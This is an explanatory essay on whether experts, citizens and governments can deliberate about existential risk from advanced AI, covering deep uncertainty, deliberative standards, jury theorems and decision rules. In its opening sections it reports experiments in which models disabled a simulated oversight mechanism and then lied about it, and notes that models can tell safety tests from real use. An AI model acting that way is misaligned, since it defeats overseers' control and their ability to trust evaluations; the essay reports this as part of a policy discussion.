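# Can humanity deliberate about the risks of advanced AI when experts disagree and the public is divided?

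## What the question asks and what meaningful deliberation requires

Deliberation about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by experts, citizens and governments to reason together about what the technology might do and how far to restrain it. The gravest risk under discussion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could lead to such a catastrophe, while others think this very unlikely. No past case settles who is right, and governments have to decide what to allow while companies keep building the systems.

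### The dispute in brief

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It calls the central danger "loss of control", in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that the people monitoring them will notice and stop dangerous behaviour.

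Humans would lose control in this way only if AI systems were able to undermine human control, they tended to use that ability harmfully, and people had deployed them where they could do damage. Because the probabilities of these conditions multiply, modest disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one researcher thinks each condition is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, and another thinks each is 10 per cent likely. The first would put the overall chance at about one in two (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and the second at one in a thousand.

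Laboratory evidence does not resolve the disagreement between worried researchers and sceptics, because they can interpret it differently. When experimenters told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. A worried researcher sees this as an early form of the danger. A sceptic can reply that the instruction invited the behaviour, and that models in such studies typically failed in basic ways or got caught, as Bengio and colleagues also noted.

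The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the sceptical case most fully, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people and organisations will stay in charge of it. They accept that AI can do harm, but think that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Both also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two sides have heard at least some of each other's arguments. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, placed the leading AI researchers Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton along a range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

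### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

People ordinarily call all of this "risk", but the economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. A car insurer does not know which drivers will crash this year, but knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Someone who opens a shop to sell a new kind of product knows what success and failure would look like, but has no record of similar shops from which to work out the odds.

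Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. For example, a couple deciding whether to emigrate may be unable to put odds on how it will go. They may also disagree about whether a good job or friends nearby would make the move work, and about how much a higher income is worth if it means seeing their parents once a year.

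AI looks like the couple's problem because people disagree about the probabilities, about what causes what, and about values. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a class of similar past events, such as car accidents, or a precise model, such as the rules and odds of poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. The published estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. People also disagree about which policies would reduce the danger. Some want to limit who may build powerful AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits could increase the danger by making everyone dependent on a few systems that might fail. Finally, some people regard extinction as vastly worse than any other disaster because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, while others don't weigh those possible lives in that way.

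Deliberation is also harder because what people expect of AI may change what happens. Jedlička uses the old example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Public alarm about AI could instead lead to resistance or regulation that makes the feared outcome less likely, so the odds of that outcome would depend partly on the deliberation about it.

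Knight thought that people facing uncertainty still form opinions, express them as odds and act on them. For a single decision, he saw no practical difference between a measured chance and a guessed one. People are usually protected because they make many decisions, so their errors partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction fits that exception as closely as anything could, since nobody would be left to make up the loss later.

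### Five tests of deliberation

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a choice together, with a willingness to change one's mind. It can go badly, and Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, the introduction to an academic handbook, chose a minimal definition so that people could speak of "bad" deliberation without contradicting themselves. Deliberation also does not have to end in agreement. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas at first treated consensus as the goal, but most later theorists ask only that, where interests or values really conflict, participants make clear what divides them and then compromise fairly or vote. So a lasting split among AI experts is not in itself a failure of deliberation.

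John Dryzek, a political theorist at the University of Canberra and one of the handbook's editors, gave a short standard in the Blog of the APA's *Defending Democracy Through Deliberative Capacity Building* (2025): deliberation should be "authentic, inclusive, and consequential". For a technical subject that changes quickly, knowledge and timing need a place as well. That makes five tests:

1. The participants are informed.
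2. They respond to reasons.
3. Those affected are represented.
4. The result can influence the decision.
5. It comes in time.

Participants can reasonably be called informed if they know the main positions on AI catastrophe, the best arguments for each and the points on which experts disagree. They can't be expected to know the right answer, because nobody has shown what it is. Even specialists may fall short of this standard. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that AI developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Some models can also now distinguish a safety test from ordinary use, so a good test result may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

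People respond to reasons when an argument influences them, rather than a threat, group pressure or a party cue (a signal of their party's position that people use instead of studying the issue themselves). The argument need not be academic. Bächtiger and colleagues count personal testimony, stories and emotion among the relevant considerations. They also hold that participants need an equal opportunity to persuade, not equal influence on the outcome, since equal influence would give a bad argument the same weight as a good one. A change of mind does not prove that someone has responded to reasons, and people who hear the other side out may have responded to reasons even if they keep their view.

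Representation is harder for this subject than for most. The usual principle is that people with interests at stake should have a voice, and an existential catastrophe would affect everyone alive as well as later generations, who cannot take part. Actual forums fall far short of this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study of 272 participants, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Of those who gave a region, 43 per cent came from North America and 36 per cent from Europe. Two people came from Africa. This imbalance weakens any claim that the experts' ranking of dangers represents the world's priorities, though it does not make them wrong about how AI systems work.

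It is easy to promise that public deliberation will influence decisions. Kris Rose, a technology policy fellow at Georgetown University who used to work at Meta, advocates public participation, but conceded in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that many early efforts to bring the public into AI policy were "nice to have" and remained separate from actual governing. The test of influence requires that a different conclusion could have led decision-makers to act differently, but not that they obey. For AI, those decision-makers include companies as well as governments.

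The most awkward question is when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In July 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss the moment to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difficulty. It used evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length of task that agents can manage on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, such a figure goes out of date within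 months of publication.

Few forums can do well on all five at once. Informing people and including those whom organisers usually leave out takes time, and Bächtiger and colleagues accept that long deliberation can hinder decisive action on an urgent matter. They advise settling for less deliberation when more would sacrifice too much of other values. That is sensible, but it assumes that people can tell how urgent the matter is, and people disagree about how urgent the risks of AI are.

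### Where deliberation can happen, and why humanity has no single forum

Experts deliberate in journals, panels and forecasting exercises. They tend to be well informed and quick, but they are few and unelected. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, that learns about an issue and discusses it. It can be both informed and representative, but people who don't take part learn nothing from it. The mass public argues in the media, in social movements and at home. It includes nearly everyone, but most people have little time to study the subject, and some political scientists doubt that study would matter much. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, whose work Bächtiger and colleagues set out to answer, argue that identity and party attachment drive voting more than opinions on issues do.

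Legislatures have influence that mini-publics lack because they can turn a conclusion into law, but only within their own borders. States can bargain over a danger that crosses borders, but diplomats represent governments, and the people those governments rule may disagree with them.

Dryzek recommends judging all these places together, as one system, because one may make up for a weakness in another. An expert panel might supply the facts, a mini-public might weigh them, and a parliament might act. This standard is fairer, since no single body has to pass every test. It also means that the connections between the bodies matter as much as the discussions inside them, because even a good citizens' report adds little if no legislator reads it.

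The connections are weakest at the level of humanity. There is no world electorate or parliament, and the companies that build frontier AI are subject to the laws of a few countries. The closest thing to a common forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations first held in Geneva in July 2026. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), it gave every government an equal seat, after a period in which the countries most exposed to AI's consequences had the least say in the rules. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, which is a reason not to treat a government's seat as a voice for everyone in the country. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make law or stop a company from training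 a model.

Citizens have also deliberated across borders. Dryzek mentions a Global Assembly on the climate in 2021, and credits international campaign groups with getting global institutions to hear a wider range of views, although most of the groups' offices and money are in the Global North. These efforts are at an early stage, and for now "humanity" can deliberate only in the sense that many separate forums do so and share their conclusions.

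### Four answers on offer

People who accept that the experts disagree still draw different conclusions about what to do.

Advocates of organised public deliberation, such as Rose, want citizens to set the values and priorities and experts to work out how to put them into practice. Others would rely on the experts themselves, or on superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), because they doubt that the wider public can judge the matter well. A third group, including Narayanan and Kapoor, prefers policies that need no agreement on probabilities because they help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. A fourth group would halt development until agreement exists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, launched a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence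 (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

These approaches overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit. A citizens' assembly could recommend a halt, and a government could adopt whistleblower protection while it waits for the forecasters. They conflict more sharply over what should happen if the disagreement never ends. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so continued disagreement counts in favour of letting developers proceed. Under the superintelligence statement, continued disagreement keeps the ban in place. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed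 it, denies that it is a ban in the usual sense and calls it a demand for adequate safety measures, which puts the burden of proof on developers. An inconclusive debate would therefore lead to opposite policies, depending on which default people had accepted before it began.

### What evidence there is

Eight kinds of evidence bear on whether deliberation can meet the five tests. Mathematicians and philosophers can work out in theory when a group should reason better than its members, or which decision rules make sense when people disagree about the probabilities, but they can't establish by theory alone whether real people satisfy the assumptions. In forecasting tournaments, researchers can observe whether informed people's forecasts converge after they exchange reasons, but can score accuracy only on questions that resolve soon, which excludes extinction. Studies of expert disagreement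 help researchers find cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

Polls can record what a representative sample of the public thinks today, though not what the same people would think after a weekend of study. Experiments can isolate whether an argument or a party cue changes people's minds, but they usually use brief messages in artificial settings. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies come closest to showing what informed and representative citizens would conclude. They don't show whether anyone in power would listen. The best evidence on influence and timing comes from history and current politics. The outcomes of earlier disputes over dangerous technologies are known, but there are few such disputes, and historians choose them with hindsight. The AI policy-making of 2025 and 2026 is the case in question, but it is still going on, and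 nobody can rerun it with more or less deliberation to see what would have changed.

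## Theory: when groups reason better or worse than their members

People deliberate together partly because they hope a group will reason better than its members would alone. Mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists have worked out several conditions under which groups do, and the dispute about AI meets only some of them.

### Majority votes and independent errors

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting a group in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one of the answers is correct. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right does not change the odds that another is. If the number of voters *n* is odd, the probability of a correct majority is

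$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and the formula adds the probabilities of every *k* that makes a majority. Suppose three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 16.6 per cent (0.55³), and the probability that exactly two are right is 40.8 per cent (3 × 0.55² × 0.45). The majority is right a little over 57 per cent of the time, which is barely better than one voter. With 101 such voters the figure is about 84 per cent, and with 1,001 it is 99.9 per cent. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards the right answer, so the wrong answer is less likely to win a majority as the number of votes grows.

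If voters are slightly worse than chance, the same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than a single voter. With *p* at 0.45, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 16 per cent of the time. People can easily be worse than chance on a particular question, for example when most of the news about it is misleading. So anyone who wants to defend a vote about AI with Condorcet's theorem needs to know whether the voters are better or worse than chance. Weather forecasters can find this out about themselves by checking their past forecasts, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to check voters' judgments against.

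The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem also requires one answer to be correct however the group votes. This holds for a jury, whose verdict does not change whether the defendant committed the crime, but it may not hold for predictions about AI, because public alarm may change what happens. The theorem fits better if the question is conditional, such as whether AI systems would escape human control if companies carried on as they are. It fits worst for questions that depend partly on values, such as whether to ban superintelligence, because many people doubt that a vote on values can be correct or incorrect.

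### Shared sources and shared errors

Independence is the assumption real voters break most often. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but they still read the same reports and learn the same concepts, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose that 101 voters all rely on the same evidence. Three times in four the evidence points the right way, and each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right. One time in four it is misleading, and that chance falls to 40 per cent. Each voter is right 55 per cent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4), but the majority is right only about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if the voters' errors were independent. Even a million voters would be right only 75 per cent of the time, because a large majority almost always goes wrong when the evidence is misleading. In the extreme case, where everyone repeats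 the view of one newspaper, the majority is exactly as reliable as the newspaper.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) called Condorcet's independence premise "notoriously violated" and proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. The theorem requires that voters face helpful evidence more often than evidence that is misleading to the same degree, and that the extra members are as able as the first ones.

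AI experts share much of their evidence because they study the same few families of models and depend on what the same few companies disclose. A hundred experts may therefore make the same mistake because of one misleading safety test, and their agreement is then little better as evidence than one expert's opinion. Agreement among experts who started from different evidence should count for more.

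When people deliberate, they share what they know, so each of them has more to go on. Deliberation and education have a value in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem that they lack in Condorcet's. But deliberation also leaves everyone relying on the same sources, so any mistakes they still make are more likely to be the same ones. To get the benefits of both shared information and independent judgment, a group could record its members' opinions before and after they talk.

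### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) modelled the search for an answer, whereas Condorcet's voters choose between answers they already have. For their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they placed 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a computer program with three different step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. A solver with these step sizes checks the solution one step ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when all of them are stuck at the same point.

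Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and teams of ten solvers picked at random reached 94.53, even though the random solvers were worse individually. The best solvers tended to use the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places, while somebody in a random team could usually find a better value.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain this. They assumed that one solver is better than all the others, that no solver makes a solution worse, and that no solver always finds the best solution. They also assumed that whenever one solver gets stuck on a solution that isn't the best, another can improve it. Under these assumptions, if the groups are large enough, a group of randomly chosen solvers beats a group of the best solvers.

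Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, used the result in her defence of democracy in the book *Democratic Reason* (2013), having set out the argument in a shorter essay, *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012). She argues that deliberation is a search for solutions, so differences in how people think matter more than how clever each person is. Nobody knows in advance which way of thinking the next political problem will need, and the easiest way to get many ways of thinking is to include many people. If there are too many to hold a discussion, she would have them choose representatives by lot. She illustrates the argument with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion and each of the others contributes something until they all see that the prosecution's case does not hold up. She concedes that if citizens share the same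 prejudice, majority rule will amplify it.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem was false as published, because it needs the further condition that no two solutions are equally good. With the condition added, she thought it trivial. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a "random" group that contains all six, who together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, and these make up the "best" group. But fifty copies of a solver do only what one copy does, and by assumption even the best solver sometimes fails. So the theorem compares everyone, including the best solver, with the best solver alone. Employers and governments can't hire fifty copies of one person,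 and fifty able people would divide up the work.

Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that had the highest possible diversity score. They did worse than the median random team, and she concluded that randomness explained the original result. Her critics have a better case on this point. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer replied that diversity does explain the result, and that her argument shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues noted that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn rejected most of Thompson's objections as a misunderstanding of how social scientists use mathematics, though he valued her discussion of randomness.

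*Revisiting Plato's Cave* (Landemore and Sakai, 2024) answered the charge of triviality by arguing that every theorem's conclusion is already contained in its premises, and that people may still find it surprising. This is true, but it does not show that the premises describe politics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) changed the premises slightly, so that members can block one another's proposals, and proved that an able group then beats a more diverse one. Romaniega used this result to show that either conclusion can follow, depending on what the modeller assumes, and did not claim that his own theorem applies to society.

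The simulation holds up better. Grim and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random team beat the team of "best" solvers on 97.6 per cent of them. But they doubted that the "best" solvers were experts in any ordinary sense. On one landscape, the numbers 4 and 12 appeared in the rules of all nine top solvers. On the next two, neither number appeared in any of them. The top solvers had been lucky, whereas we would expect a real expert to do well on the next problem too. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, skill began to carry over from one landscape to another, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse teams. Reijula and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, were more sceptical. They accepted that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but found that these models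 give no reliable evidence of when it does.

People who disagree about AI would probably also disagree about how much existing expertise applies to it. If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, people who understand how electricity and the internet spread have relevant skills, and the case for relying on experts is strong. If AI is unlike anything before it, those skills may be of little use. Whom to trust therefore depends partly on what kind of technology AI is, which is the question the trusted people are supposed to answer.

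Landemore and Sakai reviewed twenty years of work on these models and proposed a compromise in which experts have more power where the probabilities are known and ordinary citizens have more where they are not. This seems to favour citizens on AI, but the uncertainty in Hong and Page's model is milder than the uncertainty about AI. The model's solvers don't know where the good solutions are, but they can all see the value of any solution they reach, and they all want the highest value. Nobody can directly observe how much an AI policy reduces the chance of extinction, and people also disagree about what to value.

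### Reasoning alone and arguing together

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. On this argumentative theory, people thinking alone mostly look for support for what they already believe and settle for weak support, but they are more demanding of other people's arguments. If so, discussion can help people who disagree because they can share the work, with each side building its own case and criticising the other's.

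A well-known card puzzle shows the difference. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of students solved a puzzle of this kind alone, while about 75 per cent of small groups did. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, then showing them one of their own arguments as if it came from another participant. More than half of those who did not notice the argument was their own rejected it, and they rejected it more often when the answer it supported was wrong.

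These results suggest that a worried researcher and a sceptic would find more mistakes by arguing with each other than by writing separate papers. They also suggest that the mix of views in a group matters. When everyone already agrees, nobody has a reason to look for flaws, and discussion can make people's views more extreme, a tendency called group polarisation.

But anyone can demonstrate the answer to the card puzzle. Once one student says that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, the others can see it for themselves. Some questions about AI are similar. If an engineer proposes a way to switch off a dangerous system, a critic may be able to show a case in which it would fail. But no one can demonstrate that the chance of extinction is 20 per cent rather than 1 per cent, so the most confident speaker may prevail in a discussion of that number.

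### The case for leaving it to people who know

The optimistic theories assume that people inform themselves. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to, because studying an issue takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance. Even the threat of extinction may not overcome it. A voter might have one chance in ten million of deciding an election in which the better party would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. If the voter values their own life at $10 million, a well-informed vote is worth one cent to them, too little to justify an evening of studying AI.

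The purely selfish voter is an exaggeration, though. If this voter cared about 100 million fellow citizens as much as about themselves, the same vote would be worth a million dollars. In a mini-public of a hundred people, each member also has a real chance of changing the result. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on an ordinary election than to deliberating in a small group.

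The philosopher Jason Brennan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Democracy* (2016), where he defended epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argued that because political decisions are imposed on people by force, people have a right to competent decision-makers, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. Landemore and Sakai list two forms of epistocracy he has proposed: a knowledge requirement for voting, and a system that replaces the vote with an estimate of what the public would want if it had the experts' beliefs.

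For a technical risk, this case is strong. Five independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 84 per cent of the time, which is as good as the 101 voters at 55 per cent, and they would take less time. If members of the public do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Ignorant people's errors can't be relied on to cancel out, because people who see the same films and headlines tend to make the same errors. Romaniega also argued that, if Landemore's framework works at all, it supports including only people above some threshold of ability.

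The five experts are hard to identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepted that some people may know better than others but denied that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object. This objection is unusually strong for AI. The engineers who build the systems know most about how they work, but whether a catastrophe follows also depends on companies, armies and governments, which the engineers may understand no better than other people do. Someone would also have to write a test for who counts as knowledgeable, and the two camps would write different tests.

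### How can a novice choose between rival experts?

A voter or minister who wants to defer to experts still has to decide which ones. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/expert problem. It arises when two experts disagree and the novice cannot rely on any opinion of their own on the subject. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out which witness was there and which has poor eyesight. He discussed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

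Novices can't check most of the technical claims in an argument, but Goldman thought they could sometimes tell who answers objections and who avoids them. This works to some extent for AI, because much of the dispute is in ordinary language. A lay person can follow both readings of the experiments in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, for example. But novices who judge this way risk rewarding good debaters. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls any attempt by novices to settle the issue themselves extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives experts such an advantage.

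Counting how many experts hold each view works less well. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, and argued that their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, however many they are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepted that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denied that Goldman's principle holds in general. One reason to agree with Coady is that a follower may have chosen the guru carefully. AI experts do not simply repeat a guru's views, but they cluster in companies and research communities with shared assumptions. A novice would need to know how many of them reached their view independently, which a simple count does not show.

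Credentials can exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but they hardly help in choosing between experts who disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, yet they hold very different views of the danger of AI. They won the award for work on neural networks, which did not test their judgement about the future of society.

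People's interests are informative, but they can bias claims about AI risk in either direction. An employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to play down dangers that might lead to regulation. The same company may also profit from talk of danger if it persuades investors that its product is immensely powerful. Researchers and campaigners who warn of catastrophe may depend on donors who share their fears. A novice can reasonably give extra weight to someone who speaks against their own interest, and can demand evidence that outsiders can check. But if both sides have something to gain, a novice cannot tell from their biases which side is wrong.

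Goldman thought track records were the most promising evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. AI experts have records on short-range questions, such as when a model would pass a certain test, but they have none on extinction, and nobody will be able to compile one. A good short-range record therefore helps only if the skill carries over to the larger question. The same condition decided whether experts won in Grim and colleagues' simulations.

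### What goes wrong without feedback

Each of these arguments for trusting a group or an expert depends on feedback at some point. Past answers would show whether Condorcet's voters do better than chance. Hong and Page's solvers find out at every step whether they have improved. Students with the card puzzle can check a proposed answer, and Goldman's novice can wait for the eclipse. These checks are missing for human extinction caused by AI, which would happen only once, may lie decades away, and would leave no one to learn from it. The experts also share so much of their evidence that their judgements are only weakly independent, and the parties disagree about what they want to maximise.

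Smaller questions can restore some of the feedback. People can check within months or years whether a model can copy itself to another computer, whether a monitor catches it, and whether a company keeps a safety promise. A diverse group is also well suited to finding flaws in a safety plan, because once one person finds a flaw, the rest can confirm it. Theory therefore gives more reason to trust deliberation about particular dangers and safeguards than about a single probability of doom. But the smaller questions may not cover what matters, for instance if a future system fails in a way that no earlier one did.

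Condorcet's theorem also treats all errors as equal. A majority that is right 84 per cent of the time is wrong about one time in six, whether the mistake causes a needless delay or the end of humanity. The choice therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on which answer is more likely to be true.

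## Theory: choosing a policy when probabilities are disputed

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is may still agree about what to do. One hiker may put the chance of rain at 30 per cent and another at 70, and both will pack a coat, because a coat is light and getting soaked is miserable. Their disagreement would matter only if the coat were heavy. Similarly, whether people must agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe before agreeing on a policy depends on how much they would lose under each policy if they were wrong.

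### When a disagreement about probability matters

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies proceed with more powerful AI or to delay them for some years. For simplicity, suppose also that AI is either safe or dangerous. With invented numbers, if AI is safe, a delay does 5 units of harm, because people wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes. If it is dangerous, proceeding does 100 units of harm, and a delay halves that harm by giving engineers time to work on safety.

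| Loss | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 |
| Delay | 5 | 50 |

The standard way to choose is to multiply each loss by its probability, add up the results for each policy, and take the policy with the lower total, its expected loss. If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, then

$$L_{\text{proceed}}=100p,\qquad L_{\text{delay}}=5(1-p)+50p=5+45p$$

Delay has the lower expected loss when 100*p* is greater than 5 + 45*p*, which is true when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

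A sceptic who puts the danger at 0.12 per cent would proceed, because proceeding has an expected loss of 0.12 and delay one of about 5. A worried researcher who puts it at 20 per cent would delay, because the expected losses are then 20 for proceeding and 14 for delay. These probabilities are roughly those that two groups of forecasters gave in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. People choose different policies only when the threshold lies between their estimates, so two people at 10 and 90 per cent would both choose delay, even though they are much further apart in percentage points.

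The threshold depends on the size of the losses. Suppose the sceptic and the worried researcher also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, which multiplies the losses in the dangerous case by 100. In that case, the loss is now 10,000 from proceeding and 5,000 from delay, and the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. The sceptic now expects a loss of 12 from proceeding and 11 from delay, and so favours delay, as the worried researcher does, with the same estimate of the danger as before.

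The agreement is fragile, because the sceptic would want to proceed if their estimate were 0.09 per cent instead of 0.12, and nobody can tell those two numbers apart for an event with no track record. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole method for AI. They argue that the probabilities have no foundation, that nobody knows the losses either, and that sums with infinite losses tend to give absurd results. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero that AI will cause it justifies any delay, but any chance that AI would prevent extinction by some other cause would equally justify rushing ahead.

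### Rules that need no probabilities

One way to choose a policy when probabilities are disputed is to leave them out. The simplest such rule is to compare the worst outcome of each policy and choose the least bad. In the first table, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 without delay and 50 with it, so anyone following the rule would delay. But they would also delay if delaying reduced the loss only from 100 to 99 and caused a loss of 98 when AI was safe. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the economic models behind climate policy, says that decisions made this way are often too conservative.

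Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the difference between the loss a policy brings and the loss the best policy would have brought in the same circumstances. If AI turns out safe, a government that delayed has a regret of 5. If it turns out dangerous, a government that proceeded has a regret of 50, because it lost 100 and could have lost 50. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is delay, with a largest regret of 5, compared with 50 for proceeding. Iverson (2012), cited in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, applied the rule to climate policy without assigning probabilities to how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide or how much damage warming does.

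The sceptic and the worried researcher can both fill in the table without settling their dispute over probabilities, but someone has to decide which possibilities get a column. Suppose an official adds a third, in which AI is safe if handled carefully, but a reckless rival would overtake during a delay and do great harm. In that column, the loss is 0 from proceeding and 200 from delay.

| Regret | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | A reckless rival is close | Largest regret |
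|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Delay | 5 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Under the rule, proceeding is now the better choice, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. If the losses in the dangerous column are multiplied by 100 again, the largest regret from proceeding is 5,000, and delay becomes the better choice. But if the rival's recklessness could also cause extinction, proceeding may again be the better choice.

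Deciding which columns belong in the table therefore reopens the argument about probabilities. People can imagine any number of columns and leave most out because they think them too unlikely, which is a judgement of probability. It would be more honest to make that judgement openly. In the three-column table, the worried researcher who puts the danger at 20 per cent should still delay if the chance of the rival column is below about 3 per cent, and should proceed if it is higher. The two sides can then discuss whether that chance is above or below 3 per cent.

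Another odd feature of minimax regret is that a lobbyist could change the decision by proposing a policy that nobody will adopt. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to race ahead, which would bring a gain of 60 if AI is safe and a loss of 300 if it is dangerous. A government following the rule would reject the programme, because its largest regret in the two-column table is 250. But the possible gain of 60 raises the regret of every other policy in the safe column. The largest regret is now 60 for proceeding and 65 for delay, so a government that would have delayed now proceeds.

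### The precautionary principle

When a technology might do terrible harm, many people's instinct is that governments should restrict it without waiting for proof. This is the precautionary principle, which appears in European environmental law and several treaties. Few people dispute its weak version, which is only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. A strong version requires governments to restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe.

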